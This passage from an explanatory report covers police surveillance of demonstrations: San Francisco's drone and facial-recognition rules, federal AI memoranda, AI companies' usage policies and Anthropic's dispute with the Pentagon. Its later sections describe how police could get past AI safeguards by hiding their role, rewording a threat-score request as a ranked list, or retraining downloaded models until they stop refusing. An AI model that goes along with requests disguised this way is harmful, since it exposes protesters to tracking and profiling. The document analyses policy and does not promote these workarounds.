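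Police must submit an acquisition report on the tool's costs, risks and alternatives, and a policy for its use. The civilian oversight board reviews both before the council votes, and the council must decide that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including any harm to civil liberties. Police then report every year. In an emergency that threatens life, they can use an unapproved tool and report to the council afterwards. This exception could cover a march that turns violent.

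Berkeley's process produced an independent review of the proposed drones before any purchase, which is probably the ordinance's best feature. The ordinance also gives residents a stronger remedy than AB 481 does. A resident who gives the city written notice of a violation can go to court if the city hasn't fixed it within 90 days, though that is too slow to help someone planning to march next week.

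Some laws that look similar give politicians less power. New York City's POST Act of 2020 makes police publish a policy for each surveillance tool and take public comments, but the council doesn't vote on the tools.

### Facial recognition bans and the ways round them

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first big American city to ban police and other city departments from using facial recognition. Oakland and Berkeley followed that year, and Boston, Minneapolis, and Portland, Oregon, had joined them by early 2021. A ban has an advantage over an approval process, which police can satisfy by writing a good policy.

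Lawmakers later loosened several of these bans. Starting in July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's express permission. A year later, it gave general permission, with conditions. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, then in July 2022 let police use it to look for suspects in violent crimes. Both changes came as violent crime was rising, and supporters argued that police needed every lead.

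In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which KQED's *San Francisco police deploy drone surveillance after 24 year break* described as rolling back the city's 2019 ban. The voter guide, the San Francisco Ballot Simplification Committee's *Police Department Policies and Procedures*, explained that the drones and public cameras the measure authorised could include facial recognition without the Board's approval. The police could also adopt other new surveillance technology unless the Board disapproved, whereas before they had needed its approval first. No public record shows San Francisco police running facial recognition on a march from a drone.

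Officers also got round the bans by relying on outsiders. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run face searches they could not lawfully run themselves. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans officers had for two years received live alerts from a private network of cameras with facial recognition, although the 2022 rules didn't allow live use. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the report. In all three cities, the public learned of the practice from journalists, years after it began. If a ban doesn't cover requests to outsiders, police can still get footage of a demonstration searched.

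### San Francisco's first six drones

San Francisco used both kinds of approval for its police drone programme. In 2023 the police were taking the slower route. By November, the San Francisco Police Department's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2023), a draft policy for drones, had gone to the city's privacy advisory board twice, and the Board of Supervisors had yet to vote on it.

Proposition E cut that process short. It let police use drones in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations, exempted those uses from the surveillance ordinance, and barred police from keeping footage that contains no evidence for more than 30 days. Until 1 January 2027, the Board can change these provisions only with eight of its eleven votes.

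A city ballot measure can't override a state law. In a February 2024 email first obtained by the San Francisco Standard, the police department's policy director, Asja Steeves, warned colleagues that "Prop. E does not supersede state law". According to Broke-Ass Stuart, a local news site, she advised them to wait for the AB 481 process before buying drones.

The police bought six drones on 1 May 2024, a date they confirmed that July in answers to Preston's questions (Tu, 2024). In *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, written for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, Tu argues that the purchase was illegal because the department's approved policy didn't mention drones. The text of AB 481 supports Tu because it requires police to get approval before acquiring such equipment, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.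 Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate who runs the group Secure Justice, reached the same conclusion in the bar association's San Francisco Attorney Magazine. In the same article, a police official identified as Kao said that voters had wanted the department to try the technology and find the balance later, and that "we're figuring it out as we go."

48 Hills' *SF cops haven’t disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024) reported that Preston had also accused the police that spring of missing the deadline for their annual equipment report. Tu puts the delay at about half a year.

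The Board approved the drones by 9 votes to 2 in September 2024. Preston voted in favour, and Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton voted against. Tu had called for the police to return the drones, but the police kept them and faced no known penalty. Other departments could reasonably conclude that they can buy equipment before seeking approval without being penalised.

### From 350 flights to 3,500

The Board approved a small programme. The San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* listed six drones for $35,053.91 including accessories, and a second phase of 22 more for about $324,000. Officers could use them for jobs such as pursuits, investigations, searches for missing people and incidents involving suspicious devices.

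San Francisco police made about 350 drone flights in 2024, more than 1,100 between January and August 2025, and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026, according to Lipton and Hussain (2026) in the EFF article *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*. The police started flying in May 2024, so the monthly average rose from about 45 flights that year to about 700 in 2026. Melendez and Myers (2026), in *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, also found more than 600 flights a month.

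Most of the earlier flights lasted 10 to 20 minutes, according to an analysis of flight logs carried by Government Technology. If that is still true, 700 flights a month produce four to eight hours of video a day. Even with the 30-day limit, police could be holding more than 100 hours of footage at any time.

It is unclear whether the Board ever approved all of these uses. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter that the ACLU of Northern California and other groups joined, points out that the police's 2025 report listed patrols among the reasons for flights. The 2024 policy didn't authorise patrols. In summer 2026 the Board unanimously accepted that report and authorised "continued use" as the report described it. The letter's signatories object that state law requires an ordinance before a new use begins, and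 that the Board passed only a resolution, after the use had begun.

They have a good case on the wording of AB 481. The police can answer that the elected supervisors knew about the patrols and voted for them, which is most of what the law is for. But a late vote defeats the law's other purpose, letting residents object before the flights begin.

The yearly review also depends on the police's own records. The flight logs are public, which is more than most cities offer, but Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, found vague and missing entries. In June 2024 the police flew drones for more than five hours over San Francisco Pride, which has a long political history. Gazetteer SF reported that the police logged flights over such events as a "command authorized special event". A supervisor can't tell from that label whether officers were counting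 the crowd, looking for one suspect or filming everyone. The flight took place three months before the Board approved any use of drones.

### What the drone rules say about protests

The 2024 policy bars police from collecting, sharing or keeping drone data "solely for the purpose of monitoring" protests and other activity the Constitution protects. The word "solely" makes this a weak limit, because a commander who sends a drone to a march to check for blocked streets or fights has another purpose.

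In June 2026 the San Francisco Police Department proposed a new general order, a set of standing instructions to officers. The draft, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), would have allowed drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", apart from a short list of prohibited uses. It didn't mention protests. It barred officers from monitoring people because of characteristics such as race, gender, religion or sexual orientation, but didn't list political opinion. The police chief also waived a community engagement process that Proposition E had created.

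San Francisco's police oversight agency, the Department of Police Accountability, asked for rules on drones near protests. The police refused. The San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses* gives three reasons: a separate order, 8.10, already governs policing of First Amendment activity, officers who fly drones must follow the same rules as everyone else, and the drone unit "is not interested in using this tool to monitor First Amendment participants".

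One rule for all tools can be better than a separate rule for each, but police haven't always followed order 8.10. The oversight agency's audit found that the department had kept recordings that the order required it to destroy after two years, including files from the 2003 anti-war demonstrations. The police answered that they had since adopted most of the audit's recommendations, and that a digital evidence system with access logs can't be compared with old filing cabinets.

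Two events that summer made the argument more urgent. On 15 July a speaker told the commission that they had felt threatened by drones at the Trans March, an annual march for transgender rights. The minutes don't record a police reply on the drones, though the chief said an investigation into events at the march was still under way. Wired also reported that for roughly six months a sharing link had exposed live drone video, including footage of people police had detained, to anyone who found the link. The chief said the department knew of recordings of about 20 incidents over two days, and that all the flights had followed policy. At a later meeting a captain admitted that the department didn't know whether anyone else had watched, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026). In KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program*, a police spokesman said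 the department had "very strong guardrails in place".

### The vote of 14 October

The Police Commission postponed its decision on 2 September and told the department to respond to the objections by the end of the month. One commissioner, Kevin Benedicto, worried that federal agencies might obtain the footage. They might want drone video of protesters outside an ICE office, for example.

On 14 October 2026 the commission passed an amended version of the SFPD drone policy by 5 votes to 1. *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that the policy bars "general surveillance", requires a warrant to look into a home or an enclosed private yard, and allows drones for active criminal investigations, training and "public safety".

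That is stricter than the June draft, but "public safety" could justify a flight over almost any large march. The Chula Vista and Woodland departments, also in California, prohibit both general surveillance and general patrol, according to the Public Defender's letter.

The new policy can't take effect until the Board of Supervisors approves it, and the Board doesn't appear to have voted on it yet. The eight-vote rule expires on 1 January 2027. After that, an ordinary majority of six could add a ban on filming demonstrations, shorten the 30-day limit or loosen the rules.

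The city's fire and parks departments need a Board-approved policy under its surveillance rules before they fly a drone, but police drones are exempt from those rules. That leaves AB 481 as the main check on police drones. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the citywide drone policy has no clear means of enforcement. Melissa Hernandez, who worked on the police drone policy as an aide to Preston, told the site that mandatory wording "is only as good as its enforcement".

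### Washington's rules for its own AI

Neither AB 481 nor a city ordinance binds the federal agents who scanned faces in Minneapolis. Their agencies answer to the White House budget office. In April 2025, that office replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

M-25-21 sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that this includes software that identifies people in public places by matching their faces against a database, identifies criminal suspects or scores the risk a person poses. Before using such a tool, they must test it and assess its effects. Afterwards they must monitor it, train its users, keep people in charge of decisions and offer a way to appeal.

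The memorandum doesn't exempt law enforcement as a whole, but it has exceptions that suit it:

- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.
- Small pilot projects don't have to follow the minimum practices.
- National security systems are outside the memorandum.

Mobile Fortify was an early test of these conditions. In its January 2026 inventory, DHS classed the face-scanning app as high-impact, but ICE's entry indicated that it had not finished assessing the app's effects, eight months after agents began using it. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, so ICE could say it wasn't late, but the assessment would come too late for the protesters agents had already scanned.

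M-25-22, which covers contracts, requires agencies to secure their rights over government data, stop companies from training commercial AI on non-public data without consent, and keep the ability to check how a product performs. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires companies that sell large language models to the government to meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It could affect a language model that sorts social media posts, but not face-matching software.

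None of the three has a rule on demonstrations. A marcher can't sue over a breach of a White House memorandum, and the next administration can replace it without Congress's approval.

Congress has set firmer limits on who makes a drone than on whom it films. Since December 2025, a 2023 law has barred most federal spending, including grants, on drones from Chinese manufacturers such as DJI. San Francisco's first six drones were all DJI models. A city could still use federal money to buy an American drone and fly it over a vigil.

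### What a contract can fix

A police policy governs officers, and the people who wrote it can usually change it. A contract also binds the company that runs the software and often holds the data. The company can change its own usage policy without anyone else's agreement.

The most useful purchase condition for demonstrators is probably one that disables a function. A council could require the seller to deliver a drone system with face matching and person-tracking switched off, and to turn them on only after a council vote. A commander at a violent march then couldn't decide on the spot to use them. If a policy only forbids face matching, the operator can still turn it on.

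Deletion works in the same way. If the seller's system erases video after a fixed number of days, nobody has to remember to delete it, and files from 2003 don't turn up in an audit. But the contract has to stop the police from extending the period on their own. Flock, for example, lets customers change its standard 30 days. Hofer says Oakland allows its police to keep drone footage for only five days, and he calls this the "gold standard" for privacy.

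A contract can also require a log of everyone who watches, searches or copies a video, and give an outsider such as the city auditor the right to read the log. San Francisco's police rightly point out that their evidence system keeps such logs. But people could watch the live feed through the leaked link without signing in, so their names were never recorded. A contract could have required every viewer to log in and every link to expire.

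Limits on sharing are the hardest to keep, because deleting the original footage does not delete another agency's copy. A good clause would name the agencies that may receive footage, require a documented reason for each transfer and hold the recipient to the same deletion date. The draft order of June 2026 instead let the drone programme's manager share footage with "relevant partner agencies" under existing laws and agreements.

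The best tests of such limits involve licence plate readers rather than drones. In September 2025, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California alleged that San Francisco police had given agencies in Georgia, Texas and elsewhere direct access to the city's plate database, and that some searches cited ICE. Ten months later, the police chief told the commission that an audit was still under way.

Some other cities moved faster. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in August 2025, after state officials found that the company had let border agents search Illinois plate data. Flock then reinstalled cameras it had taken down, and the city sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding their removal. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, switched off their Flock cameras after their own review found that outside agencies had searched the data without the city's permission.

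Both cities enforced their limits by leaving, after the searches had happened. There appears to be no published case in which a city won damages for this kind of breach or enforced a contract to protect people at a demonstration. Marchers usually can't enforce the contract because they aren't parties to it. A city with an ordinance like Berkeley's could solve this by writing the same terms into the use policy its council approves, so that residents could go to court if the police broke them.

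## Do the rules of AI companies and robot makers bind the police?

A company's rules can limit how police use its products, but they can't stop police from buying a different company's product. The big AI companies now forbid much of the surveillance that worries demonstrators, but they have kept the right to make exceptions for governments, and police mostly buy face-matching software from specialist firms. The biggest test so far came in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic kept its limit, and the Pentagon began moving its work to other suppliers.

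### What the companies forbid

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tightened its wording on police in October 2026. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar anyone from using its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". They also bar live facial recognition in public places, facial recognition databases made without people's consent, and predictions that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". The last rule closely follows the EU AI Act, including the word "solely", so it has the same gap.

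OpenAI tells customers they may "never" use its services for these purposes. A later passage lets the company exempt chosen partners from "certain restrictions" but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether it can waive these bans.

A separate, undated OpenAI document, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, rules out mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as including "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and using AI to "retaliate against people for the lawful exercise of rights". That is close to what the observers in Maine accuse immigration agents of doing. But a police force could argue that its monitoring of a protest group is authorised and constrained if a commander has approved it and set an end date.

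As written, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Customers may not use Claude to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes", including decisions about whom to investigate. They also may not track people without consent through their movements, faces, online activity or associations, either live or from data collected earlier. The policy names facial recognition and predictive policing as examples.

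Police can still use Claude for legal research and for aggregated or anonymised analysis. Anthropic can also sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to their work, if it judges the safeguards adequate.

The table lists the other main companies. The older entries are commitments the companies made publicly on the dates given, and some may have changed since.

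| Company and date | What it barred | Who had to comply | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Live facial recognition in public, face databases without consent, crime prediction from profiling alone | All customers | Police uses need approval; case-by-case exceptions |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Facial recognition, tracking, predictive policing, suggesting police decisions | All customers, including through resellers | Contracts with chosen government customers |
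| Google, December 2024 | Tracking people without consent, using biometrics without legally required consent | Users of its generative AI | Google may allow uses whose public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Microsoft, May 2024 | Facial recognition through its Azure OpenAI service | US police; elsewhere, only live use on mobile cameras | Police outside the US had more room |
| Meta, April 2025 | Collecting or inferring private information without a legal right to it | Users of its Llama 4 models | US security agencies could use Llama from November 2024 |
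| Amazon, June 2020 | Police use of its Rekognition face comparison | Police | Searches for missing people |
| Boston Dynamics, 2026 | Arming its robots or using them to intimidate | All customers | US police may buy, but must publish a policy |
| Axon, 2019 | Face matching on its body cameras | Axon itself | Axon could change its mind |
| Clearview AI, 2022 | Selling its face gallery to most private companies, under a court settlement | Clearview itself | Government agencies are its main market |

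The companies with the strictest rules on facial recognition don't depend on selling it to police. Clearview's settlement barred most private buyers but let it keep selling to police. A ban by OpenAI or Anthropic therefore makes little difference to face matching, because police hardly need those companies' tools for it. The AI companies' rules matter more for reading and summarising thousands of posts, because a general-purpose language model is probably the best tool for that.

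Some of these terms, such as Meta's rule, add little to the law. Police in most countries are allowed to read public posts, so an officer who collects an organiser's public posts probably has the "legal right" that Meta's licence requires.

### From the contract to a refusal

A company's usage policy binds a police force by contract, as it does any other customer. The force accepts the terms when it opens an account, and the company can end the service if the force breaks them.

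The company may also check who the customer is. OpenAI does this through its approval rule for police, although the rule relies on the police force to request approval. Government customers that buy through a reseller may have to answer questions later. Terms published by Carahsoft, an American firm that resells software to public agencies, require customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service.

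Once an account is running, software looks for signs of misuse, and staff can warn, slow down, suspend or remove the user. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, an average of about 8,000 a day. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and the company overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. The figures don't include the reasons for the bans, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether any of the accounts belonged to a police officer.

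Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests, and they add filters that block some answers as it writes them. The best public evidence that this affects government users is a September 2026 court opinion in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The judges noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

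A model's refusal, like a function that the seller has switched off, works before the harm is done. But the model works only from the text it receives. If an analyst pastes in forty posts and asks for a summary, the request looks much like one from a marketing team, and the model cannot reliably detect that the user is a police officer.

### Where companies lose sight of their products

Many public agencies use AI through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which runs the model on its own computers, rather than buying it directly from its maker. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally can't see customers' prompts to Claude on those two clouds, or its answers. Anthropic's policy still applies there, and Claude can still refuse requests, but Anthropic's staff can't watch for misuse, though the cloud company could if it chose to.

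This arrangement exists for good reasons. A hospital or a court wouldn't want an AI company reading its files, and a police force shouldn't want one reading its witness statements. But the same privacy also prevents the company from seeing an officer's search for a protest organiser.

OpenAI requires companies to get approval before giving others direct access to its models, but it exempts applications that only use a model to power a feature. A firm that sells police a social media monitoring tool could fall under that exemption. The firm would still need approval for a law enforcement purpose, so much would depend on whether it tells OpenAI who its customers are.

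Models whose weights can be downloaded are the hardest to control. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on a private computer, where the maker can't monitor its use or suspend an account. Meta released its Llama models this way. Its licence still applies, but Meta would have to find out about a breach and then sue. A technically capable user can also retrain such a model until it stops refusing. If Claude refused to give a police force a threat score, the force could get one from a downloaded model the same afternoon, though that model would probably be weaker.

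Governments can also negotiate their own terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, and these separate agreements may be secret. OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which each decision about a government use will guide later ones. It promises to share those decisions "with the company", meaning its own staff, and accepts that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". Because the public can't read these decisions, they are of little use to someone who wants to know whether police may run her group's posts through ChatGPT.

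OpenAI's published rules don't stay still either. Its list of changes has 14 entries since February 2021. The latest gave customers 30 days' notice.

### Three requests after one march

Suppose a city police force has filmed a large march and expects another next month. An analyst wants names for the people in the footage, a summary of the organisers' posts, and a threat score for each organiser.

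Anthropic's policy clearly bars police from using Claude to identify marchers from recorded footage, because it covers facial recognition and the analysis of data that police have already collected. Police couldn't get round the ban by having Claude operate another firm's face-search website, since Anthropic lists AI agents' use of facial recognition software or websites as an example of what it bans. OpenAI's ban on face databases made without consent probably applies too, since hardly anybody consents to having their custody photograph in one, but its ban on live identification doesn't, because the march is over. Microsoft's 2024 rule would stop an American police force from using the Azure OpenAI service for this.

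The analyst could still get names, because the force could run the footage through the face-search software it already uses, or through Clearview. The law on this varies by state and country, and in most of the United States no statute forbids it.

Whether Anthropic's policy allows Claude to summarise the organisers' posts depends on what the analyst asks. If she asks how many people say they are coming and which stations they plan to use, Claude can give an aggregated answer, which the policy allows. If she asks what each organiser has posted this month and whom they have been talking to, she is monitoring named people's online activity and associations without consent, which the policy bars. The first question is also more useful for planning road closures and deciding how many officers to send.

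OpenAI's rules would require her force to apply for approval before asking either question. The company could reasonably approve the first. The second would be harder to decide, because OpenAI's principles leave room for authorised, limited monitoring, and police would describe theirs that way. Google's 2024 rule against tracking people without consent also seems to cover the second question, while Meta's licence probably allows both.

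This is also the request most likely to get past the safeguards. If the analyst uses an ordinary account and doesn't mention her job, her request looks like routine office work. The model will probably comply, and monitoring software will have little to flag.

Anthropic's policy bars giving each organiser a threat score on several grounds, as predictive policing, as scoring someone's trustworthiness without notice or consent, and as suggesting whom to investigate. OpenAI bars classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Its separate rule on predicting crime applies only if the prediction rests "solely" on traits or profiling, so police could argue that a score based on what an organiser wrote is allowed. They would still need a person to review the score before acting on it.

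The analyst could avoid the word "score" by asking for a list of organisers whose posts mention confrontation, with the most worrying first. This would still rank people by threat and break Anthropic's policy, just as a numerical score would, but a model or a filter is more likely to miss it. Most people on the list would probably be harmless, as with any attempt to spot a few violent people in a crowd.

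Company rules limit police use of facial recognition least, because police have other suppliers. They limit threat scoring most, because few reputable products offer it. For analyzing social media posts, the effect of the rules depends largely on whether the police analyst is honest about who she is.

### Pauses, pledges and a resignation

Companies were limiting police use of their technology before the current AI models existed. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for a year to give Congress time to pass rules. Congress didn't, and in 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. Organisations looking for missing children and trafficking victims could still use the service.

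Amazon's pause is the longest-running of these limits, but it is hard to show that it changed much. Few police forces were known to use Rekognition, and other firms, including Clearview, kept selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon had also hoped for a law, and the pause may have made one seem less urgent. Still, a company that quietly broke such a promise would have faced an outcry, which is a modest kind of enforcement.

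Microsoft made a similar promise in the same week of 2020, saying it would not sell facial recognition to American police until a national law governed it. In May 2024 it tightened the terms of its Azure OpenAI service, through which customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that the new terms barred US police from using the service for any facial recognition. Police elsewhere could not use it for live recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled surroundings. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* treated the worldwide rule on mobile cameras as the main change.

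Microsoft's worldwide rule covers only one of its services, and London's police buy their face matching from a specialist company. The rule as reported also doesn't mention cameras fixed to lamp posts, which London's new system uses. A British force could therefore scan a whole march without breaking Microsoft's terms.

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Seven weeks later, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill. The pledge did not affect that vote, because the city's robots were mostly bomb-disposal machines from companies that hadn't signed.

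The pledge publicly committed Boston Dynamics, but it does less to prevent misuse after resale. In 2024, Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree said it didn't sell to the military. That could be true even if the robot was a Unitree, since anyone can buy one and mount a weapon on it.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against face matching on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive announced a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools. The board had recently advised against even a small police trial of such drones. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

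An advisory board depends on the company listening to it, and the members seem to have had more influence by resigning than by giving advice. Axon's earlier promise has not fully lasted either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watchlist.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In most of these cases, companies limited themselves and no customer fought back, but Anthropic's limits met resistance. In 2025 Anthropic reworded the police section of its policy. Its *Usage policy update* described the change as a clarification that kept surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring restricted. Soon afterwards, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, the news site Semafor reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the rules.

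Anthropic's larger fight was with the military, which had used Claude since 2024. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on keeping its contract's bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly directed his department to label the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, started removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required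 the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Anthropic called this a contradiction, which is a fair point if the product was a danger, though the Pentagon could answer that it needed time to replace it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two separate legal powers. The company has since won one case and lost the other.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
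|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | Refused to suspend the label while the case went on |
| 27 August | Federal trial court, northern California | Permanently blocked the measures as unlawful retaliation |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | Upheld the label under a 2018 supply chain law, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

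In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that the military may choose its suppliers freely but had punished Anthropic for its speech. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a blog post that quotes CNN's report, says she found "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" and also found that the company had been denied a fair process beforehand. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government could reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it could not tell other federal agencies to cut ties or tell military contractors to stop unrelated business with the company.

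In its April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court instead attributed the label to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulating AI. It found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and it counted the model's refusals, which make a usage policy effective, as part of the evidence against the company.

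The label under the 2018 law therefore still stands. As of November, the full court had not yet said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that it will, because since 2018 the same court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

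Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other models. Anthropic's limit therefore applied only to its own product. Whether the Pentagon gained the uses that Anthropic refused depends on what the new suppliers agreed to. OpenAI, for example, still rules out mass domestic surveillance in its published principles.

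Police forces cannot put a company on such a blacklist, and a city that dislikes a company's terms doesn't buy its products. The case may still affect policing, because other AI firms have now seen what can happen to a supplier that refuses a federal customer, and ICE and CBP are federal customers too.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

Todd Blanche, speaking for the Justice Department after the April order, wrote that control over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The same argument applies to the police. Voters can remove a mayor who lets officers film a vigil, but they can't remove an AI company's staff, who decide in private what counts as surveillance and may live in another state.

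Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, makes a more careful version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a supplier that takes the contract and then keeps control over lawful uses of something the customer has come to depend on. This is a problem for police too, because an investigator relying on a tool during a riot needs to know beforehand which uses it will block.

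OpenAI partly agrees. Its principles state that democratic institutions, rather than a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. But OpenAI also lists uses that it won't support regardless.

One argument for letting companies refuse is that nobody has to sell to the police. A firm that makes a general-purpose model may also know its error rates better than the officer using it. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, backed Anthropic in court with a brief about how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and how dangerous AI could make that data (ACLU and CDT, 2026). When a legislature has set no rules, a company's refusal may be the only limit.

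The democratic argument is also weaker for police than for the army, because elected officials often haven't made the decision that the company would be overruling. Police can try out a monitoring tool or borrow one from another agency without any vote. A company that refused to supply threat scores for organisers would be frustrating an elected body if the city council had debated and approved them, but it would only be disagreeing with a commander if a police unit had bought the software on its own authority.

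The commercial argument also has limits, because a company that is free to refuse can later reverse that decision. In February 2025 Google dropped a seven-year-old promise not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms, and voters had no say in that either. Company rules can also be too strict. Anthropic's ban on facial recognition makes no exception for finding a man who threw a concrete block at an officer, whereas European law allows police to use the technology to search for him under certain conditions.

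Thayer and Judge Lin both accept that a company may decline to sell and that the government may then buy from someone else. They disagree about what the government may do to the company afterwards. Their agreement matters more to a demonstrator, because it means that a company's refusal protects her only until police find another supplier.
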